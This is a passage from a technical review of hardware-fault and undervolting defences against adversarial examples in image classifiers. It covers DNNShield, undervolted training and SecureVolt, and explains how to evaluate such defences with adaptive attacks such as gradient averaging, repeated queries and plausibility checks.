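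Majumdar and colleagues designed their defence for devices such as phones and self-driving cars. If 10% of normal pictures set off a false alarm, a car that classifies 30 pictures a second would get three a second, too many to stop for each one. An online service could use the alarms more easily, because it can count them per user. Someone running HopSkipJump sends hundreds of altered pictures, most of them close to the decision boundary, and would trigger alarms on far more than 10% of them.

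### Matching the noise to the model's confidence

The same four researchers next studied adversarial examples that a model misclassifies with high confidence. In *DNNShield*, they rebuilt two existing hardware defences, approximate multipliers and Fu and colleagues' random precision, for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They report that the correction rate fell below 20% and the detection rate below 50% as the confidence of the examples rose.

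A higher fixed error rate did not solve the problem. Injecting errors into VGG-16's intermediate results at rates below 50% detected very few adversarial examples, and a rate of 100% detected most of them but also flagged 80% of clean pictures. In *HASI*, an earlier version of the work, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) tried fixed noise levels of 10% and 90%, and neither separated clean pictures from adversarial ones.

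The detector sets the noise for each input according to the exact model's confidence. It uses little noise when confidence is low, because more would change the predictions for many clean pictures, and a lot when confidence is high, because clean pictures can then tolerate it.

Comparing two runs cannot detect adversarial examples by their margins alone, because in the simple model of noise on the margin, a clean picture and an adversarial example with the same margin flip equally often at every noise level. To look for another difference, the group ran 1,000 clean pictures and 1,000 adversarial examples eight times each at various noise levels. At similar confidence and noise, the outputs for adversarial examples changed more. Like Dziedzic and Krishnan's curvature results, this fits the idea that adversarial examples sit in small pockets of the wrong class.

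The noise comes from randomly dropping weights, that is, treating them as zero. DNNShield processes each input in these steps:

1. The chip runs the exact model and records its confidence, which sets a maximum drop rate.
2. For each filter (a group of weights that scans the picture for one pattern), the software picks a random rate between zero and that maximum.
3. It drops that share of the filter's weights, starting with the smallest, and the chip runs the thinned network.
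4. The chip measures how far the two lists of class probabilities, $p$ from the exact run and $q$ from the noisy one, lie apart:

$$d = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The order in the third step matters because losing a few large weights can change the result completely. When the group dropped weights without regard to size, the detector flagged more than 90% of clean pictures. The method also allows much more random variation than random precision, which chooses from about a dozen networks. In VGG-16, each of the 4,224 filters in the convolution layers gets its own random rate.

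The distance $d$ ranges from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, and it carries more information than a comparison of labels. If the exact run gives 0.9 for "yield" and 0.1 for "stop", and the noisy run gives 0.6 and 0.4, the label stays the same, so Majumdar and colleagues' detector would accept the input. But $d$ is 0.6, which may be large enough to flag the input as suspicious.

DNNShield immediately accepts an input if $d$ is very low and flags it if $d$ is very high. Otherwise, it makes another noisy run, averages the distances and compares the average with two less demanding thresholds. If the result is still unclear after four or eight noisy runs, it accepts the input. More than 80% of clean pictures need only one noisy run, and fewer than 10% need more than two.

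### DNNShield's results

The group tested fourteen variants of Carlini-Wagner and EAD on ImageNet. The table gives the published averages.

| Defence | Detected, VGG-16 | Detected, ResNet-50 | Clean pictures flagged, VGG-16 / ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNNShield | 86% | 88% | 6% / 6% |
| Feature Squeezing | 55% | 79% | 6% / 3% |
| Approximate multiplier | 36% | 15% | 29% / 19% |

The fourteen individual results for DNNShield average 90% and 94%, higher than the published averages, and those for Feature Squeezing average 67% and 86%. The publication does not explain why its averages differ from these. DNNShield scores higher than Feature Squeezing on both sets of averages, though by less on VGG-16.

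DNNShield's advantage over Feature Squeezing comes from the high-confidence attacks. Against one of these, a strong version of EAD on VGG-16, DNNShield detected 93% of the altered inputs and Feature Squeezing detected 4%. Feature Squeezing did better against the version of Carlini-Wagner that changes as few pixels as possible. It caught every example on both networks, while DNNShield caught 67% on VGG-16 when the attacker aimed at the next most likely class.

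With one input in a thousand adversarial, a detection rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 6% would make 1.4% of alarms real.

On an FPGA with circuits built for dropping weights, a protected run took 1.53 times as long as an unprotected one on ResNet-50 and twice as long on VGG-16. The extra circuits added about 1% to the logic and 4.5% to the switching power. Without these circuits, a protected run takes 2.43 to 4.47 times as long as an unprotected one on an ordinary processor and 15 to 25 times as long on a graphics card, where generating the random numbers takes most of the time. Feature Squeezing takes at least four times as long as an unprotected run.

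Undervolting could hardly produce this kind of noise, because the chip would have to change its voltage for each input and hit a specific error rate. If the error rate rose as steeply as it did on SecureVolt's processor as the voltage fell, a single 4 mV step of the voltage controller on Majumdar and colleagues' board would change the rate about a hundredfold.

### A missing attack and a plausibility check

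Neither detector was tested against PGD, whose examples tend to land far inside the wrong class. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested PGD against detectors that disturb the picture instead of the network. They used fourteen CIFAR-10 models and measured the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing gives 0.5.

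Random noise alone scored only 0.58 at a limit of 2/255, 0.22 at 4/255 and 0.06 at 8/255. A score near zero means the attacked pictures were almost always more stable than the clean ones, so a detector that looks for unstable answers would flag the wrong pictures. Combining noise with five other changes, including blur, rotation and image compression, raised the scores to 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 at the same limits. Hardware errors may behave differently from mild noise in the picture, and DNNShield's noise grows with confidence, but these results show that any detector that relies on random errors needs to be tested against PGD.

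There is also a mathematical reason to be suspicious of high detection rates. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every change up to a size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to $\epsilon/2$. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. If the attacker changed the original input by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search will succeed, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so its label is correct, because the detector rejects every misclassified input within that distance. The search is far too slow to use, but the proof can be used to check whether detection claims are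 plausible. For 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

The same check applies to DNNShield's results. On ResNet-50 it caught 84% of one set of EAD examples whose average $L_2$ change was 17.4. If it did as well against every change of that size, it would imply a classifier that withstands an $L_2$ change of 8.7, which covers every change of up to about 5.7/255 per pixel value. That classifier's robust accuracy would be roughly 60%, allowing for ResNet-50's own mistakes and the false alarms. Fu and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network reached 42.88% under PGD at the smaller limit of 4/255, so DNNShield's detection rate probably holds only for the kinds of attack it was tested against.

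More recent work on detection in hardware does not rely on computational errors. *AdvScan* (2026) describes a detector for microcontrollers that measures the chip's power draw during a single run and applies a statistical test for unusual deviations. In 318,400 test cases with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms.

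## Undervolting only while the model trains

The defences described so far all rely on errors in the finished model. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi and colleagues undervolt a graphics card only while the network trains, then run the finished model at nominal voltage, without errors. They had found that the card's errors were too small to change a trained network's predictions, but thought that the same errors, repeated throughout training, might still lead to weights that are harder to attack.

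Training repeats one step many times. The computer calculates the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a little way against it. With errors, the step becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\nabla L(w_t) + \delta_t\right)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\delta_t$ is the combined effect of the errors. The errors occur in the forward pass, which produces the predictions, in the backward pass, which produces the gradient, and in the weight update. Majumdar and colleagues kept errors out of the weight updates, but Omidi and colleagues kept the voltage low throughout training.

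### An ordinary network to attack

The finished model always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no noise for an attacker to average out. The decision boundary also does not change between when the attacker makes an adversarial example and when they use it. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from the trained weights.

Undervolting only during training makes the defence easier to deploy, because the device that runs the model doesn't need voltage control, and temperature and ageing stop mattering once training ends. It also makes the defence easier to test. The exact model and the deployed model are the same, so "white-box attack" has only one meaning, and anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat the attack at full speed on ordinary hardware.

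### The experiment

Omidi and colleagues trained three networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10: LeNet; VGG-6, a small six-layer network; and MobileNetV3, a deeper network designed for phones. They trained each network with and without adversarial training, at both nominal and reduced voltage. Each reduced-voltage run used the same starting weights, training settings and random seeds as the matching nominal-voltage run. When adversarial training ran at reduced voltage, the card also generated the adversarial examples at that voltage.

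The researchers lowered the voltage until training became unreliable, then used the lowest setting at which it still finished reliably. They ran all the trained models at nominal voltage and attacked them with PGD, using 100 steps of size 0.007 and raising the limit on the input changes until accuracy approached zero.

The undervolted network was more robust in every comparison. After normal training, it was more accurate at every limit where either network still classified anything correctly, and the gap widened as the limit grew. After adversarial training, the gap was widest at medium and large limits. Omidi and colleagues present these gains only as curves, without accuracy figures, so their size is hard to judge. They report that the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3.

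### Errors about as small as rounding

A graphics card already rounds every 32-bit result, which can change it by up to 6 parts in 100 million. A flip in the lowest mantissa bit changes the result by at most about twice as much. Since most of the card's flips were in the low-order bits, the typical error is probably not much larger than the rounding error in every training run.

They argue that the errors add up over millions of training steps. But they also describe the errors as unbiased, which means the errors average to zero and mostly cancel. A million independent errors of one part in ten million add up to only about one part in ten thousand.

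Rare large errors could matter more, and a few of the flips were in the exponent. However, a count of flipped bits doesn't measure the size of an error. The number 2 and the largest 32-bit floating-point number below it differ by less than one part in ten million, yet 31 of their 32 bits differ.

Ordinary training can involve much more noise than the undervolted card adds. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, a 2025 study of 16-bit arithmetic, multiplied the same numbers alone and in a batch of 16. The results differed by one part in 10,000 to one part in 1,000, at least a thousand times more than the change from flipping the lowest bit of a 32-bit number. If noise as small as the undervolted card's made networks robust, 16-bit training should have a much larger effect.

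### How much two ordinary runs differ

Tiny errors can still produce a very different network, because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network twice on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount before the second run. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. Both ended at about 90% accuracy, but with different weights.

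They then trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness. New starting weights, a new order of examples and small irregularities in the graphics card's software all had about the same effect. When the card's software was the only source, two trained networks disagreed on 10.5% of the test pictures on average. Morin and Willetts (2020) similarly found in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* that fixing every seed left 74% of the usual spread in accuracy.

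Matched seeds therefore don't make two runs comparable in the way Omidi and colleagues intend. Even one flipped bit would probably send the undervolted run to a different network, and an ordinary repeat at nominal voltage might also produce a different one. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did find, in *The Butterfly Effect*, that the effect of a single small change fades quickly if it comes later in training, but undervolting causes errors throughout. Summers and Dinneen found that continuing randomness introduced after 50 of 500 passes still caused nearly as much variation as randomness from the start.

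Amplification explains why the undervolted network is different, but not why it should be more robust. Comparing one undervolted run with one normal run cannot show that undervolting improved robustness, because robustness can vary far more between runs than accuracy does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy between networks was 0.057 percentage points. They also ran a program on each network that tries to prove that changing each pixel by at most 0.007 cannot alter the prediction. It succeeded for 54.3% of the test digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

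A network that did well on half of the digits also did well on the other half. The same may apply to curves of accuracy under attack, because every point on a curve comes from the same trained network. A network that is better by chance can stay ahead at many perturbation limits, so a consistent lead is weaker evidence than it looks. However, Le and Cao measured the robustness that a program could prove, and accuracy under PGD may vary less.

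Accuracy under attack varies less after adversarial training. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs of an 18-layer network on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, with accuracy under PGD between 22.1% and 22.5% and a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If Omidi and colleagues' adversarially trained networks vary as little, even a one-point gap between two of them would probably not be due to chance. Their adversarial-training result is therefore potentially the stronger one, but its value depends on figures they don't give.

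Undervolting also did better in every comparison, and three networks trained in two ways give at least six. If each were a coin toss, undervolting would do better in all six about once in 64 tries, so pure luck is fairly unlikely, provided that Omidi and colleagues did not leave out any runs.

### Would flatter minima explain it?

Omidi and colleagues suggest that the errors may favour flat minima, which are sets of weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. A simple case shows why this might help against altered inputs. For a single layer that only multiplies and adds, changing the input by a fraction $\rho$ has the same effect as changing the weights by that fraction:

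$$w(x+\rho x) = (w+\rho w)\,x$$

If the loss barely responds to the change in the weights, it barely responds to the change in the input either.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, extended this argument to whole networks and found that it holds only near the point where flatness was measured. Their measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is

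$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) \sum_i \phi_i^2$$

where $w$ now stands for the last layer's weights, $p_j$ for the class probabilities and $\phi_i$ for the inputs to the last layer. The middle sum depends only on confidence. With two classes at 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.48, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.02. The loss therefore looks flat wherever the model is confident, even if it is confidently wrong. Walter and colleagues found that gradient attacks often push examples into just such regions.

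Flatness fits poorly with the reported gains. It should help most against small changes, but the undervolted networks' advantage grew with the size of the changes. Omidi and colleagues also do not report measuring flatness.

They attribute MobileNetV3's smaller gain to its depth. A deeper network has more activation functions and pooling steps (which merge neighbouring values), and they say these absorb small errors. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) partly supports this. In small simulated networks, activation functions filtered out some of the noise and pooling reduced it. But noise in the first hidden layer did more harm than noise in the last, because the later layers amplified it. Depth can therefore either reduce the effect of errors or increase it. Absorption also matters less if, as Summers and Dinneen found, changing one bit is enough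 to alter the whole training run.

### What larger noise does

Researchers had trained networks with hardware-like errors before, but for a different purpose. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, wanted networks that keep working when low voltage corrupts the memory that holds their weights. Each step of their training method works as follows:

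1. Limit every weight to a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and round it to 8 bits.
2. Calculate the gradient with these weights.
3. Flip each stored bit with a small probability, such as 1%, and calculate the gradient again.
4. Combine the two gradients and update the original weights, without errors.

The errors start only after the loss has fallen below a set value, because networks trained with errors from the beginning sometimes failed to learn.

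Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on one fixed pattern of errors, as someone might do for a particular chip. With 2.5% of bits flipped, the test error was 7.4% on that pattern but 61.6% on random ones. Defences like Majumdar and colleagues', which adapt the network to one chip's errors, may share this weakness. In an extended version, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), Stutz and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. After 320 flips, the test error was 26%, compared with more than 90% for an unprotected network. "Robustness" in both papers means tolerating flipped bits, so the results don't show whether the networks resist altered pictures.

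In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights during training to prepare networks for analogue hardware. Training with more noise than the finished model would face gave the best results for every noise level they tested, whereas Klein had found that the two noise levels should match.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, did test altered pictures. They added noise to one layer of a LeNet-type network and retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures of clothing, repeating each experiment ten times. Unstructured noise, independent and of equal size for every value, helped only a little against strong attacks. Noise shaped to imitate the way attacks shift the layer's values helped much more. Adversarial training still did better, with 74% accuracy under PGD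 at a limit of 0.1, compared with 57% for the shaped noise.

| Study | Noise during training | Noise in the finished model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omidi and colleagues | Mostly flips in low-order bits, the smallest worth about one part in ten million | No | Higher accuracy under PGD; no figures |
| Stutz and colleagues (2020) | 1% of all weight bits flipped | Yes | With 1% of bits flipped, test error of 7.4%, compared with 32% without clipping or error training |
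| Jacobson and colleagues | About 2–8% of the largest weight | Yes | With strong noise in the weights, accuracy of 61%, compared with 47% after ordinary training |
| Preble and colleagues | Variance of 2 per value, with an activation function that limits values to between −1 and 1 | Apparently | Under AutoPGD, an automated version of PGD, at a limit of 0.16: 4% with unstructured noise, 33% with shaped noise, 0% without noise |

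The other three studies used far more noise than the undervolted card is likely to have produced, and in all three, strong training noise somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Omidi and colleagues say that their networks reached full clean accuracy, as one would expect if the errors had almost no effect as noise. They cite a 2019 method by Lecuyer and colleagues as evidence that training noise improves robustness, but that method also adds noise when the finished model runs.

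### Only one attack

PGD is a reasonable first test for a network without randomness. One hundred steps of 0.007 can move a pixel by up to 0.7, far more than the usual perturbation limits. Unlike in Guesmi and colleagues' tests of their approximate multiplier, accuracy also approached zero at large limits, as it should when an attack works.

But PGD can still stall on a very confident network. If the correct class's score leads the others by more than about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the gradient becomes zero. If undervolted training merely made some networks more confident, they could look more robust under PGD without being so. Omidi and colleagues report no other attack and no repeats of PGD from different starting points. AutoAttack includes attacks that avoid this problem and would run on these models unchanged. *RobustBench* (2020) repeated AutoAttack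 with four seeds on each of four models and found almost the same robust accuracy each time, so most repeated runs should be training runs.

### Controls that would settle the question

One control is to train the same network twice at nominal voltage with identical settings. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, ran this check before testing how small arithmetic differences alter training, and all five repeats matched bit for bit. If two nominal runs on Omidi and colleagues' card also match bit for bit, any difference at reduced voltage comes from the undervolting. If they don't, the card's ordinary irregularities can produce a different network even without undervolting. Summers and Dinneen report that making the card's software fully repeatable slows it by about 15%.

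The experiment also needs some intermediate voltages and perhaps ten seeds at each voltage, the number Preble and colleagues used for each of their settings. If the errors cause the gain, robust accuracy should rise as the voltage falls towards the lowest stable setting.

Researchers could also train networks at nominal voltage while flipping bits in software, at the rate and in the positions that Omidi and colleagues measured. If these networks were as robust as the undervolted ones, the gain would come from the bit flips, and anyone could get it without lowering the voltage. Undervolting would then be useful only for the power it saves during training.

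## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows of it

Robust accuracy is measured only against the attacks that somebody ran, and a better attack can lower it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas to prove it robust its designers would have to show that no attack works. Designers therefore have to attack their own defence as hard as they can.

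Athalye and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights, the design of the defence and the distribution of its random numbers, but not the numbers the defence will draw next. Against an undervolted chip, this attacker knows the fault rate and which bits tend to flip, but not which multiplications will go wrong in the next run. Athalye and colleagues do not consider a model more robust if the defence only slows the attacker down, for example by making an adversarial example take ten seconds to produce instead of one.

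### Step 1: look for signs of a useless gradient

PGD and Carlini-Wagner follow the gradient, so they fail if it is missing, wrong or too noisy. The adversarial examples still exist in that case, and another attack may find them. Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when the design of a defence causes this problem, and they describe three kinds.

| Kind | Cause | Error-prone hardware that may produce it | How an attacker gets round it |
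|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | The output jumps as the input changes, so the derivative is missing or wrong | Approximate multipliers | Compute the output with the real circuit and the gradient with a smooth approximation |
| Stochastic | Every run adds different noise | Undervolted chips, analogue memory, random precision | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very long chain of calculations shrinks the gradient to nothing or blows it up | None of the designs described so far, as a rule | Restate the search so that it avoids the chain |

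Guesmi and colleagues found that their multiplier's error jumps abruptly as the numbers being multiplied change, and they count this unpredictability as an advantage. Athalye and colleagues defeated a software defence that had similar jumps because it replaced each pixel value with a row of on/off values. Under its designers' own attack, a CIFAR-10 network protected this way kept 50% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.

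That defence was one of nine that they took from a single conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partially. They list five warning signs:

1. A single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
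3. Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the picture without limit.
4. Trying 100,000 or more random changes turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
5. Raising the limit on the change does not help the attacker.

A model can pass all five checks and still have a masked gradient. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, offer a more systematic version of the fourth check for models that contain no randomness. They pick between one and six directions in which to change the picture and try every point on a grid along those directions. Two directions with 51 positions each give 2,601 pictures. They then run PGD restricted to the same directions and compare the results.

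On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On a network whose defence was already known to mask gradients, one run of PGD found 63% of the vulnerable images and the grid found 95%. The check would suit approximate multipliers, chips whose errors always occur in the same places, and networks trained on an undervolted card.

### Step 2: average the gradient over many runs

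When the errors change on every run, a single gradient partly shows how to fool the network and partly how to exploit errors that won't come back. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages out the second part. At each step the attacker runs the faulty model $k$ times on the same picture and steps along the average gradient:

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(x^t; r_i),\, y\big), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)\right)$$

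Here $r_i$ stands for the errors in run $i$ and $y$ for the correct class. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary PGD.

Averaging gradients over repeated runs helps quickly because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If a pixel's true gradient is a third as large as the spread of the noise, one run gives the right sign 63% of the time, the average of ten runs does so 85% of the time, and the average of twenty 93%.

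Of the software defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, stochastic activation pruning was the most similar to undervolting. It randomly sets some neurons to zero on every run, and its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack. With $k = 10$, Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, while EOT reduced it to 0%.

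The number of runs needed depends on the noise and on the limit. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain beyond ten. In *DRIFT* (2025), which tests a newer random defence, going from ten samples to twenty lowered robust accuracy by 1.06 points at a limit of 1/255 and by 6.34 points at 8/255. Going from five samples to twenty lowered it by about 19 points at limits between 4/255 and 8/255. A tester should therefore keep doubling $k$ until accuracy stops falling, and report the accuracy at each value. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) treats the variance of the gradient as the main obstacle, and reduces it further by carrying momentum over from earlier steps.

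Each individual gradient also has to be accurate. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with a generative model before classification. Its designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they had only approximated the gradient through the cleaning process. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed the gradient exactly, averaged 20 samples per step and measured 42.75%. A rival attack with a less direct objective left 61.57% under the same checks. The exact attack also reduced robust accuracy to 6.08% for a related defence that cleans pictures with a different kind of generative model.

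Even good averaging may not remove all the masking. Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that the best direction of attack changes with the random numbers, so no single change to the picture is best for every draw. They attribute the remaining gap to randomness and distinguish it from the robustness that persists when the random numbers are fixed.

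An undervolted accelerator usually can't compute gradients, so the attacker would compute them in software with injected errors, or run the forward pass on the chip and the backward pass on the exact model. A black-box attacker can also use averaging. Nguyen and colleagues let the attacker send each picture five or ten times and average the scores. This weakened their random defence even when the total number of queries stayed the same, so that the attacker could make only a fifth or a tenth as many changes.

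The effect is large when the attacker uses more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested the Square attack with up to ten queries per change on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random-noise defence and 70% against two others, one of them apparently Nguyen and colleagues' noise in the hidden layers. The paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the scores, resisted the attack better.

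To adapt HopSkipJump, the attacker only has to query each input several times and take a majority vote on the label. If the model gives its usual label in 70% of runs, a vote over five runs returns that label 84% of the time, and a vote over 25 runs returns it 98%.

### Step 3: push past the boundary, then confirm

Noise can easily undo an attack that stops at the decision boundary. The attacker should therefore measure how much the margin varies from run to run and require the wrong class to lead by several times that amount. If the noise in the margin is normally distributed, a lead of three standard deviations flips back in about one run in 740. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, this only requires raising $\kappa$, and the tests in *DNNShield* showed that fixed-rate approximation loses most of its effect on such examples.

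Testers can also overrate an attack. If a noisy model misclassifies a picture in 5% of runs whatever the attacker does, a 100-step attack will appear to succeed 99% of the time when the tester counts the first wrong answer as a success. Du and colleagues therefore saved the finished adversarial example, classified it 50 times with fresh noise and took the combined answer. They did the same with clean pictures. With DiffPure, the combined answer was more accurate than a single run on clean pictures (93.33% against 89%) and slightly less accurate on adversarial ones (42.75% against 45.69%).

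Fifty runs may be too few for some defences. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that testers usually use at most 10 to 30 runs, but it needed about 150 to get a stable result for its own defence. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Even under this rule, stochastic activation pruning fell below 10% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

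They also recommend scoring each picture against the attack that works best on it. If one attack fools the model on half of the pictures and a second fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who tries both.

### Step 4: let the attacker try again

A noisy model gives an attacker something that a fixed model does not, which is a new chance with the same input. If an altered picture fools the model in 20% of runs, the chance that it works at least once in ten tries is

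$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. It matters when an attacker can easily make many queries and needs only one success. The attacker only has to send the same input again, without access to gradients or scores. Storing the first answer would not help much, since changing one pixel slightly makes a new picture.

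Lucas and colleagues tested this on a defence that adds random noise to copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. Even with 100 copies per vote, the random version's accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's stayed level.

Keeping the noise the same from run to run does not eliminate adversarial examples. An example that would have worked in 20% of runs now either always works or never does. An attacker with ten sufficiently different examples, each with a 20% chance of working, again has an 89% chance that at least one works, but has to make ten examples instead of one.

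Average accuracy does not show how well a model resists an attacker who can try each picture several times and needs only one failure. Islam and colleagues report that AlexNet at a fault rate of $10^{-5}$ kept 81.09% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, averaged over ten repeats. If the same 19% of pictures failed every time, accuracy after ten attempts would still be 81%, but if every picture failed independently in 19% of runs, it would be 12%. The paper does not report the results for each picture, which are needed to tell where the model lies between these two cases.

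Some devices are more exposed to repeated attempts than others. If a car's camera classifies 30 pictures a second, an attacker who has altered a road sign gets ten tries in a third of a second, but the car can also wait for several frames to agree before it acts.

### Step 5: compare with models known to be robust

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, scores each model under AutoAttack with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. AutoAttack's standard version is meant for models without randomness, so a noisy defence needs the version that averages gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses that version and also reports PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, the Square attack, and adversarial examples made on another network. Accuracy kept falling as PGD took more steps, which suggests that the gradient was still useful to the attacker. Accuracy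 was 86.81% on clean pictures and 81.81% under Square, but Square is a weak test of a random defence unless the attacker averages the model's answers over repeated queries.

These attacks are slow, so testers often use few images. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) compares a random defence with leading RobustBench models on 512 images, using up to 200 steps of PGD and 20 samples per step. With 512 images, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about four points, so a two-point lead could be due to chance.

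The scores of established defences also help testers judge whether a result is plausible. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 18 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 than on clean pictures. If a network without adversarial training appears to lose only one or two points, the tester should first suspect a problem with the attack.

### SecureVolt under this test

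Unlike several of the other groups, Islam and colleagues attacked the faulty models themselves. But their paper describes averaging the final accuracy, not the gradients.

The results clearly show the second warning sign. At a fault rate of $10^{-5}$, ResNet-50 classified 77.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy was about 77% under white-box PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit, and 73% under HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels. Islam and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that the model resisted the stronger attacker better. They attribute this to errors inside the network, which disturb the gradient at every step of a white-box attack but affect a black-box attack only through the output.

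That explanation is probably right, but it describes a stochastic gradient, which EOT is designed to handle. SecureVolt cites Athalye and colleagues' paper to criticise gradient masking in other defences.

Their transfer tests support the same conclusion. HopSkipJump examples made on the exact AlexNet and transferred to the faulty one left 69.13% accuracy at a fault rate of $10^{-5}$, while attacking the faulty model directly at the same $L_2$ limit of 3.5 left 79.58%. Ignoring the defence was thus the better attack, and the faulty AlexNet's robust accuracy at that limit is at most about 69%. PGD examples made on the exact model left 70.42%, compared with about 82% for direct PGD, but these figures are less comparable because the transferred examples had a larger limit.

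PGD also looks weak on the exact model. It left the undefended AlexNet with 16.8% accuracy at an $L_2$ limit of 2.5, five times the usual benchmark limit for CIFAR-10. A working attack should reduce accuracy to almost zero at that limit.

The fifth warning sign is that LeNet-5, at a fault rate of $10^{-4}$, kept about 78% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ version of Carlini-Wagner with limits of up to 1 on the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 1 lets the attacker replace the digit with any other picture. However, Islam and colleagues normalised the pictures before training and do not say which units the limits are in. If they are in normalised units, a limit of 1 would be roughly 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is still a very large change.

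A flipped bit also has no useful derivative, so the software that injects the faults needs some rule for handling it when computing the gradient, such as treating it as a constant. The paper doesn't explain which rule it used, and a poor choice would shatter the gradient as well as making it noisy.

AlexNet also fails the plausibility check, because $L_\infty$ PGD lowered its accuracy by only about two points even though it wasn't trained to resist attacks. SecureVolt's experiments show that simulated faults disrupt ready-made attacks, which has some value against an attacker who has only those, but they don't show how robust the network is to an attacker who adapts. Testing that would take fairly little compute, because the faults are already in software. With 100 steps and 20 samples per step, PGD would need 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture.

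### Majumdar and colleagues' informed attackers

Majumdar and colleagues did design attacks with knowledge of their two-run detector. Both attacks extend the $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner and use ImageNet pictures.

One attacker knows that the defence relies on errors but has no access to the victim's hardware. This attacker adds random noise to the model while making adversarial examples. The other attacker makes them on a device it controls that has the same defence. Both sets of examples were then tested on a different simulated device, which had its own pattern of errors.

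| Error rate | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, attacker with another device | 81% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Detected, attacker who adds random noise | 88% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

The perfect score at 2% comes at a setting where the device also flags a fifth of clean pictures.

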